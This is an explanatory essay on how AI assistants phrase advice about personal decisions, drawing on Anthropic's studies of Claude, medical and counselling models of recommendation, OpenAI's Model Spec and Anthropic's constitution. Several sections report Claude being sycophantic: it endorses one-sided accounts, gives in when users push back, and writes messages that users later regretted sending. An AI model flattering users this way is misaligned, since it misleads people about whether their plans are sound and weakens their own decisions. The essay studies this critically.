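The instructions for rating action distortion, the potential for users to act against their values, divide an assistant's wording into three types. Collaborative wording consists of questions such as "What feels right to you?" Recommendations include "You might consider". Directives, which the instructions associate with moderate and severe ratings, include "You should", "You need to" and "The answer is". Even "I would strongly advise" counts as directive guidance, especially if the assistant repeats it.

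This category is much broader than directive wording such as "you must". It groups "you should take the job", an ordinary recommendation, with "do this immediately". The scheme has no obvious place for "I'd take the job" and doesn't include permission phrasings.

The researchers used directive guidance to help decide which conversations counted as risky. It was one of the criteria Haiku used to select conversations for closer study, and it could raise the rating Opus gave them. Because the phrase "you should" could itself contribute to a high rating for action distortion, finding it often in highly rated conversations wouldn't be evidence that it makes people hand over their decisions.

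In the summaries of conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, direct commands were less common than complete scripts, in which Claude wrote a message for the user to send. Users replied "perfect" or "I'll send this" and came back for the next one. In about 50 cases, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, often to a partner or relative, and many regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

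A user who asks "what do I say to her?" and gets a finished message will reasonably take it as advice to send that message, even though the draft contains no "you should". A draft can leave the user less to decide than an order such as "You need to tell her how you feel", which still leaves the user to choose the wording.

In conversations about families, Claude gave users something close to permission. When users asked "am I selfish" or "do I owe her", Claude told them that they were "not wrong" or that they "don't owe them anything". Telling someone that they owe their family nothing lifts an obligation, much as "it's okay to skip it" does. Many of these users then made major decisions about confronting relatives or cutting off contact. But Claude had also called the relatives "toxic" or "narcissistic", and a person who believes that has a reason to stay away even without permission.

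### What users and preference models reward

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations in which people had given Claude's replies a thumbs up or a thumbs down. About 80% of the ratings were positive. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for all three kinds of potential. The researchers say the pattern was consistent across subjects, so people rating relationship advice more generously than computer code doesn't fully explain it.

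Users gave below-average ratings when they had acted on the AI's guidance and regretted it. This is unsurprising because Opus identified those cases by looking for expressions of regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

Ratings like these can affect how future assistants talk. Developers often train a *preference model*, which predicts which of two replies people would prefer, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score well. Suppose that 85% of tired users approve of "Stop working and eat something", while 75% approve of "What feels more doable to you?" Training on their ratings would make the first kind of reply more common, even if many of those users later wished they had decided for themselves, because they gave their ratings before they found out how things went.

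To test whether a real preference model rewards disempowering replies, the researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited such replies, for example by having the user ask what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected the one that scored highest on a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. If the model rewarded disempowering replies, selecting from more candidates should have produced more of them, but the proportion hardly changed.

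This preference model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged such replies overall. This is somewhat reassuring, but the result comes from one model and an artificial set of conversations. A model trained directly on thumbs-up ratings might behave differently.

The appendix includes four pairs of replies in which the more directive one got the higher score. In many preference models, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would prefer reply A to reply B:

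probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The study doesn't say whether its scores work this way. If they do, they imply the percentages in the last column.

| What the user needs | Score of more directive reply | Score of less directive reply | Implied preference for more directive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone to decide what they do next, as they are tired and hungry | 0.84 | −0.14 | 73% |
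| Advice during a toddler's tantrum | 1.25 | 0.56 | 67% |
| Advice for tonight about an upset daughter | 1.85 | 1.23 | 65% |
| Advice on whether to send a flatmate a message | 1.03 | 0.63 | 60% |

The researchers chose these pairs as examples of the model favouring the disempowering reply, so they don't show how often it does. The replies also differ in more than wording. The tired user had written "just decide for me", and the less directive reply began by declining to do that. In the third pair, one reply said to forget the homework for tonight and the other said it still had to be done.

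The tantrum pair is the closest to a fair test, because both replies told the parent to keep the television off and suggested nearly the same words to say to the child. Only the less directive reply added that the parent knew the child best. But the more directive reply also assured the parent that they were "doing the right thing", which may have raised its score.

The higher-scoring replies may also not have been worse. A hungry person who can't think straight and asks to be told what to do may be well served by "go eat something". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the approval ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. They also admit that the AI model that labelled the replies was unreliable. It sometimes labelled replies with identical advice differently, either because one added a phrase like "but you know best" or for no apparent reason.

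### Approval from an assistant that gives in

Anthropic's study of personal guidance found Claude sycophantic in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Its examples of sycophancy include agreeing that a partner is "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side, telling someone that quitting their job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", and describing an expensive purchase as "a great investment in yourself".

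None of these replies contains "you should" or "you must". "Sounds like the right call" seems tentative, but it still endorses a serious decision on very little information, and someone who already wants to quit could take it as permission. A check for forceful language would miss it, although it may do more harm than a blunt "you need to find another job first".

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. Anthropic thinks this is because it trains Claude to be helpful and empathetic, which makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure. The way Anthropic measured sycophancy may also contribute, because its grader considered whether Claude kept to its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that part if the user never challenges it.

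When a user argues with the assistant until it agrees, the assistant is, if anything, the one deferring. But the user may still come away thinking that an independent adviser has approved the plan, as many participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments seem to have done when an AI took their side. The user could then cite the assistant as an authority, though they didn't treat it as one during the argument, by telling a worried spouse that even Claude thought the plan was a good idea.

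These rates can change from one model to the next. Anthropic created artificial conversations based on the ways users push back, had Claude write two replies to each, and had another copy of Claude grade the replies against the company's written principles. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training included this process, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from these conversations.

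### Did the wording cause the deference?

Both studies cover only Claude users and rely on AI models to judge the conversations. A different assistant might attract different users and talk to them differently. Neither study has a comparison group, so we can't tell whether a person who asks Claude "what should I do?" before every text message would, without Claude, decide alone or ask a friend just as often.

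A more basic problem is that a rating for the whole conversation doesn't show whether the user's deference or Claude's directive wording came first. Anthropic emphasises that users usually asked for what they got, with requests such as "write this for me", and describes them as "voluntarily ceding" their agency. A user who says "tell me what to do" is likely to get a reply that starts with "you should", and in that case the deference produced the wording. But Claude may also have said "you should" early on, unprompted, and the user may have learned to expect instructions.

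Sharma and colleagues found that, in conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, users most often relied on the assistant to a stable degree, returning for guidance at each new decision, although a substantial number relied on it more as the conversation went on. If directive replies made people steadily more deferential, reliance should usually grow during a conversation, so the stable pattern suggests that many users were ready to be told what to do when they arrived. But the researchers could examine only one conversation at a time, and some of those users may have picked up the habit in earlier conversations with Claude.

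## Guidance on wording advice about personal decisions

Many of the people who asked Claude what to do seem to have already been willing to be told. Doctors, counsellors and therapists have long argued about how to answer such people, and AI developers have now published their own guidance. Most of this guidance rests on ethical argument or professional experience, and very little on experiments comparing different wordings.

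### Four kinds of doctor

Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel's *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992) describes four roles a doctor can take, each based on a different assumption about the patient's values.

| Model | Doctor's role | Assumption about the patient's values | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Guardian | Doctor and patient share them | Picks the best treatment and encourages the patient to agree |
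| Informative | Technical expert | The patient already knows them | Gives the facts and carries out the patient's choice |
| Interpretive | Counsellor | The patient is unsure of them, or they conflict | Helps the patient work them out and suggests what fits |
| Deliberative | Friend or teacher | Discussion can change them | Argues for what seems most worth pursuing |

The Emanuels imagined a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who had recently divorced and gone back to work. An informative doctor would tell her the risks and benefits of each treatment and leave the choice to her. An interpretive doctor would notice that she wanted to fight the cancer but also to have a life outside the hospital, and might suggest that radiotherapy suited these wishes better than chemotherapy. A deliberative doctor would try to persuade her that some of her aims deserved more weight than others.

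The Emanuels generally preferred the deliberative model, although they accepted paternalism in emergencies. One objection is that doctors have no special training in what people should value. The Emanuels replied that a doctor should only persuade, never coerce, and should keep to values that bear on health. The objection is harder to answer for an AI assistant, because a patient who dislikes one doctor's values can look for another, but a single AI system could press the same values on millions of people.

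A patient can't tell from the wording of a recommendation which model the doctor is following. A guardian who has already decided, a counsellor who has listened carefully or a friend who wants an argument could each say "I'd have the radiotherapy". The patient can tell them apart only by what the doctor asked beforehand and how the doctor responds if the patient says no.

### Recommending without deciding

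Timothy Quill and Howard Brody (1996), in *Physician Recommendations and Patient Autonomy*, thought that some American doctors had overreacted against paternalism. To avoid influencing patients, these doctors listed the options and the odds and kept their opinions to themselves. Quill and Brody called this the *independent choice* model and argued that it confused autonomy with independence. A patient choosing between two operations with no help from the surgeon is independent, but she may have less control over her life than a patient who has heard what the surgeon would do and why.

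In the *enhanced autonomy* model, the doctor finds out what matters to the patient, recommends a treatment based on that, and argues openly if they disagree. The patient still makes the final decision. The doctor thus claims epistemic authority but gives up deontic authority, as in "I'd recommend the shots today, but it's your decision."

People who are free to refuse a recommendation may not feel able to. In Gurmankin's experiment, a doctor's recommendation led some people to give up the treatment they would otherwise have preferred. Quill and Brody rely on conversation to protect the patient, since a doctor who has asked about the patient's priorities is at least basing the recommendation on them. This protection is much weaker when a user types one line to an assistant and gets a recommendation back.

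### The rule against advice in genetic counselling

Sheldon Reed, who coined the term "genetic counselling" in 1947, wanted to separate the work from eugenics, whose supporters had told people whether they should have children. Genetic counsellors later adopted the word "non-directive" from the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought that clients should find their own solutions. A non-directive counsellor tells a couple how likely their child is to inherit a condition and what life with it may involve, but doesn't advise them on whether to have the child. If the couple asks "What would you do?", the counsellor explores why they want to know.

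The geneticist Angus Clarke questioned whether counsellors could avoid steering their clients. In *Is non-directive genetic counselling possible?* (1991), he argued that offering a prenatal test implies a recommendation to take it, which in turn implies a recommendation to end the pregnancy if the test finds a problem. On this view, the counsellor has steered the couple before saying anything about what they should choose. An assistant that brings up resignation letters when a user complains about work may steer the user in a similar way.

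In *Nondirectiveness in genetic counseling*, Susan Michie and colleagues (1997) examined 131 genetic counselling consultations. These contained an average of 5.8 statements of advice and 5.8 evaluative ones. Neither the counsellors nor the people they counselled described the sessions as uniformly non-directive. Some of this advice was probably harmless, since telling someone to bring their sister's test results doesn't tell them whether to have a baby. Still, the study suggests that a profession can believe for decades that it should only inform people while also advising them.

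Seymour Kessler, a psychologist who trained genetic counsellors, thought his colleagues had misunderstood the ideal of non-directiveness. He argued in 1997 that it means helping clients to direct themselves, which takes skill, and that a counsellor who simply avoids questions isn't doing this. He reserved "directive" for persuasion that uses deception, threats or coercion, so a counsellor who says "I'd have the test, for these reasons" isn't necessarily being directive.

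The right wording also depends on what the decision is about. Counsellors now often work with people who carry gene variants that greatly raise their risk of cancer, and medical guidelines recommend regular screening for many of them. Withholding that recommendation to stay neutral could lead to a patient's death. No guideline exists for whether to have a second child or go to a cousin's wedding.

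### Permission as treatment

The American psychologist Jack Annon made permission a formal part of therapy. He published the PLISSIT model in 1976 to help professionals deal with sexual problems. Its name lists four levels of help:

- Permission: the therapist reassures people that what they do, feel or imagine is all right.
- Limited information: the therapist supplies facts that bear directly on the worry.
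- Specific suggestions: the therapist proposes something to try, after taking a history of the problem.
- Intensive therapy: the therapist treats the problems that remain, or refers the person to someone who can.

Each level requires more skill than the one before. Annon expected many people to need only the earlier levels, so a nurse with little training could help many patients and refer the rest. A man who worries that his fantasies are abnormal may need only a professional who is not surprised by them.

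Annon treats permission as the smallest intervention, whereas philosophers such as Lewis associate it with a master who controls what others may do. The two views are compatible. The man worries because of a rule he has picked up, and the therapist can reassure him quickly because he believes the therapist knows which rules are real. The same words from a friend might not reassure him. Annon also didn't intend permission as blanket approval, and wanted clients to understand any harm that could follow from what they were doing.

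"Permission" can also mean permission to raise a subject. Bridget Taylor and Sally Davis, who published an extended version of the PLISSIT model called Ex-PLISSIT in 2006, emphasised giving patients permission to bring up sexual concerns. An assistant that says "It's fine to ask me about this" claims authority only over the conversation, so it can say this truthfully. It is less clear whether it can truthfully say "It's fine to do it".

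Researchers have tested PLISSIT in several trials, most of which compared a course of counselling with routine care. These trials can show whether the counselling as a whole helped, but not whether the permission did, because patients also received facts, suggestions and an hour or more of someone's attention.

### Asking the client for permission

In *motivational interviewing*, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for treating addiction, the counsellor asks the client's permission before giving advice. A counsellor might ask a smoker what she already knows about nicotine patches, then say, "Would it be all right if I told you what has helped other people?" If she agrees, the counsellor gives a little information and asks what she makes of it. Practitioners call this sequence *elicit–provide–elicit*.

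Asking permission before giving advice lets the client decide whether to hear it as well as whether to follow it. A client who asks "What do you think I should do?" has already given permission, so the counsellor needn't ask again. Most people who consult an assistant have likewise already asked for advice, and "Would you like my opinion?" would only delay the answer. Asking permission is more useful before the assistant raises something the user hasn't asked about. For example, a user who asks only for the price of a flight to a wedding hasn't invited a view on whether to attend.

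The evidence for asking permission before giving advice is indirect. *The Technical Hypothesis of Motivational Interviewing* (Magill et al., 2014) combined 12 studies in which coders had classified what counsellors and clients said. Clients talked more about changing when counsellors followed the method (a correlation of 0.26) and less when they broke its rules (−0.17). But the first figure covers advising with permission together with other approved behaviours, such as affirming the client's strengths, and the second covers advising without permission together with confronting and warning, so neither isolates the effect of asking permission. The correlations may also arise partly because counsellors find it easier to be patient with clients who already want to change.

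Miller and two colleagues tested a broader difference in style in 1993. They randomly assigned 42 problem drinkers to receive feedback from a confrontational counsellor or an empathetic one. The two styles did not differ significantly in their overall effect on drinking. However, the more a counsellor confronted a client, the more the client was drinking a year later. Confrontation could have made clients drink more, or clients who were determined to keep drinking could have provoked more confrontation.

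People don't always mind advice they haven't invited. In a 2016 trial by Paul Aveyard and colleagues, English family doctors spent about 30 seconds raising the subject of weight with each of 1,882 patients who had come about something else. Four in five patients found the conversation appropriate and helpful. In a 2019 Cochrane review of motivational interviewing for smokers, Nicola Lindson and colleagues found too little good evidence to say whether the method helped people quit. Asking permission is polite and quick, which is reason enough to do it when advice may be unwelcome. But nobody has shown that asking in itself changes what people do afterwards.

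### Should an assistant keep its opinion to itself?

The case for giving only information is partly about whose decision it is. In *Owning Decisions*, Zeiser (2024) separates three questions about responsibility that people tend to conflate: who deserves the blame, who can justify the decision, and whose decision it was. He focuses mainly on the last, which he calls *attributability*. A decision belongs to someone to the extent that it reflects their own value judgements.

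Zeiser's main example is Susan, a recruiter who uses an AI system to rank applicants. On her own, Susan would look for team spirit and specialist skills, and would be wary of workaholics. The system weighs experience against education in its own way, which she can't fully see. If she follows its ranking, she still signs the offer letter, but the choice reflects values she never endorsed. Zeiser calls this an *attributability gap*. He thinks it exists even if the system happens to value exactly what Susan does, because she hasn't had the chance to agree to its values.

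A recommendation is especially likely to open such a gap, since it assumes an aim, an acceptable means and a way of weighing the costs. Information leaves more of this to the person. In another of Zeiser's examples, a system reports that a mole may be cancerous, and the patient and doctor still have to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. Likewise, "I'd leave that job" depends on weighing a steady salary against free evenings, while "your savings would last four months" leaves that weighing to the person.

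Zeiser doesn't treat information as neutral. People who build a descriptive system choose what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. Someone who relies on the system also adopts its standards of evidence, such as how sure to be before calling a mole suspicious. These standards are part of a person's character too, since they distinguish a careful doctor from a hasty one. But we all rely on other people's findings, so Zeiser treats ownership as a matter of degree and leaves open how much each decision needs.

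His cases concern recruiters, doctors and judges, who decide about other people and are accountable for those decisions. Someone deciding whether to leave a job may owe nobody an explanation. But the question of ownership seems at least as pressing here, because the user has to live with the values that the decision reflects.

An assistant's choice of facts can favour one option, and a user who senses this can't easily argue with it, because the assistant hasn't stated a view. Refusing to give a view can also be evasive. If a user has set out the whole situation and asks "So would you go?", another list of considerations may leave them annoyed and no better informed.

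When an assistant gives reasons for a recommendation, the user can examine the values behind it. Zeiser describes a distinction by Kevin Baum and colleagues between disagreeing about facts and disagreeing about what the facts count for. For example, an assistant might say "I'd stay until you have an offer, because you have four months of savings and you told me debt frightens you." The user can correct the fact ("my partner could cover the rent for a year") or the weighting ("debt frightens me less than another winter there"). Both corrections are harder if the assistant only says "I'd stay". A list of considerations with no recommendation doesn't show which one the assistant thinks is decisive.

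Zeiser suggests that a system could reveal its value judgements so that people can endorse or reject them, or let people adjust it to their own. An assistant can do both in a single exchange by asking what matters most to the user and then showing how the answer depends on it. Zeiser also draws on Michal Gal's ranking of algorithmic assistants, which runs from those that carry out a person's stated preferences to those that predict preferences from data. The predictive kind is the most paternalistic and the hardest for users to check. This is a problem for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations and tailors its advice to them without telling the user.

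Giving reasons for a recommendation is a limited safeguard. Participants in Landes and colleagues' experiment changed their views as much after padding as after good arguments, so people don't necessarily examine the reasons they get. An AI system's stated reasons may also differ from whatever produced its answer. Even so, users need those reasons if they want to check a recommendation.

Permission is harder to defend because it usually comes with no reasons. It works best for people who have already decided but feel guilty. A nurse who has accepted a new post and can't stop thinking about her short-staffed ward doesn't need the salary figures again, and "I'd take the new post" reopens a decision she has already made. "It's okay to go" addresses her guilt, but it also implies that the assistant has the right to forbid her from going, and she may come back to ask about her next decision.

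An assistant may be able to relieve the nurse's guilt about leaving without claiming the right to forbid it. It could say "You don't need anyone's permission to leave," which means there was no restriction to lift. It could also say "You've worked your notice and written a handover, and I don't think you owe them more than that." This is a moral judgement, but the nurse can dispute it by mentioning a promise she made to her manager. Both replies rely on one side of the story, as Claude did when it assured users that they didn't owe their families anything.

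### What OpenAI asks of its models

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* stated that its models should help people make "their own best decisions" and should not steer them with an agenda. The *Model Spec* is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In a later version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI explained that it made as many rules as possible easy to override, partly to avoid being paternalistic.

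In its August 2025 statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, OpenAI wrote that when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, "ChatGPT shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with the user. The company said that it would soon introduce this behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions. The policy closely resembles non-directive counselling and is open to the same objections. ChatGPT still chooses which pros and cons to mention, and a user whose boyfriend has started reading her messages may need to hear more than a balanced list.

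On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises agency as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new text covers both help that goes too far and help that falls short. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing the old and new versions, describes a rule for users who ask for work that would bypass a skill they want to learn. The model should briefly explain the trade-off, without giving an unwanted lecture, and let them choose whether it does the work for them or with them.

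In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI considers it a violation either to place the order straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or to refuse flatly, which gives that request too much weight. The model should ask whether the cake is a deliberate exception or whether the user would rather wait a little.

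This user has asked in advance for binding counsel, as Hobbes described. Under OpenAI's preferred reply, the user can still suspend the arrangement at any time. The reply is a question that reminds users of their own rule and lets them apply it, rather than a permission ("you can have one") or a recommendation ("I'd skip it").

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Spec passage about a user who hasn't set a rule and might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out and help the person reflect, but it should not act on its own guess about what they would eventually decide, because "substituting its own judgment" risks "paternalism or worse". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

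Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers". Several considerations favour the same reply, so neither the model nor a human reader learns what to do when they conflict. The cake example seems open to this complaint. The user has already told the model what they want on reflection, the stakes are trivial, and a question would barely inconvenience them. The example offers little help with a user who has stated no such preference and asks for a resignation letter at two in the morning. Asking "Are you sure?" might prevent a serious mistake, but it might also insult someone who has been thinking about resigning for a year.

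The Spec also bears on whether the model should give an opinion, since by default the model should approach questions objectively. Newsroom America reports that users can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but that it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks they want to hear. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes this more simply as being able to take a side when asked. It isn't obvious that "Should I leave him?" counts as asking. "Tell me honestly what you'd do" comes closer, although arguing for a side on request still differs from offering a considered judgement.

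All this describes what OpenAI is aiming for. The company says its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin notes, and the examples don't show how often ChatGPT replies as they recommend. OpenAI has also dropped most of its detailed style rules so that the model can adapt to each person's preferences. The choice between "you can" and "I'd" may therefore depend largely on the user.

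### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, emphasizes frankness more. It describes Claude as able to give advice "based in real care rather than defensive caution" and tailored to the person's situation. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", so it may choose its words kindly but shouldn't be vague to avoid controversy. An answer that lists pros and cons to avoid giving a view could fall short of this standard.

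The constitution also tells Claude to respect people's "right to make decisions within their own purview". If someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing and support their reliance on it only where they would endorse this on reflection. Together, these passages come close to Quill and Brody's position, in that Claude should give its honest view and accept the user's decision.

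Anthropic adds a test for manipulation that helps in judging phrases such as "it's your call". If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. An assistant could comfortably disclose that it uses the phrase because the decision is the user's, but it could hardly disclose that it does so because people comply more when they feel free.

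The constitution is somewhat at odds with how Anthropic's own researchers have rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues treated "I would strongly advise" as a warning sign, but a frank adviser who saw a serious danger would say something very similar. The two approaches are compatible if strong advice is acceptable when it comes with reasons and worrying when it replaces the user's thinking. However, a rater who looks mainly at the phrase will miss that difference.

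Claude also falls short of the aim, for example by being sycophantic about relationships. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect, so a user can't assume that a warm "sounds like the right call" is Claude's honest assessment.

### Where regulators draw the line

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) distinguishes guidance from advice. A firm that explains how pensions or shares work is giving guidance. For most authorised firms, regulated advice requires a *personal recommendation*, which presents a particular investment as suitable for the customer or takes the customer's circumstances into account. Tentative wording makes little difference, so "given your age, you might consider this fund" can be advice. The FCA also warns that information can amount to advice if a firm selects it in a way that tends to influence the customer.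 Since April 2026, authorised firms with the right permission have been able to offer *targeted support*, which falls between guidance and advice. They can suggest a product or a course of action to a group of people with similar circumstances, such as those drawing down their pensions too fast, without fully assessing each person.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes a related distinction for software that supports medical decisions. Under a 2016 law, such software isn't a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that it supports a health professional and lets that person independently review the basis for its recommendations. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the law narrowly and generally excluded software that gave one specific treatment instead of a list of options from the exemption. In January 2026, the agency said it no longer intends to enforce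 the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly, though the FDA may leave some of it unregulated for other reasons, for example because it only encourages a healthy lifestyle.

### One question about a job

Suppose a user has disliked their job for two years. They have no other job offer and enough savings for four months, and they have told the assistant that debt frightens them. Their team is short-staffed, so they feel guilty about leaving. They ask, "Should I hand in my notice?" Each invented reply below is meant to follow the approach named beside it.

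| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| The Emanuels' informative doctor | "Your savings would last about four months after your final pay. Staying while you look would protect your income but leave less time for applications." |
| The Emanuels' deliberative doctor | "I think you're giving your team too much weight and your own security too little. Look after your income first, and leave when you have an offer." |
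| Quill and Brody | "I'd wait for an offer, because you've told me debt frightens you. If staying frightens you more, tell me, and I may see it differently. You decide." |
| Non-directive counselling | "What would leaving now give you that leaving in the spring wouldn't?" |
| Annon's permission | "Lots of people leave when their team is short-staffed. It's all right to go." |
| Motivational interviewing | "You want to get out, and you're worried about money. Would it help to hear how other people have managed the gap?" |
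| Zeiser | "My answer depends on how you weigh a steady income against getting out soon. Which matters more to you?" |
| OpenAI's August 2025 statement | "Leaving would end something that makes you miserable, but you'd have four months to find work. What would have to change for you to want to stay?" |
| The October 2026 Model Spec | "I can help with the letter. You have no offer yet, so would you like to go through your budget first, or write it now?" |
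| Anthropic's constitution | "I wouldn't resign yet. Four months is a thin cushion, and the staffing is your manager's problem to solve. But it's your life, and if you've had enough I'll help you write the letter." |

The approaches would differ more if the user replied, "Fine, but what would you do?" Quill and Brody's adviser would already have answered. A non-directive counsellor would probably ask what the user hoped to learn from the answer, while a model following the October 2026 Spec might now treat the question as an explicit request to take a side.
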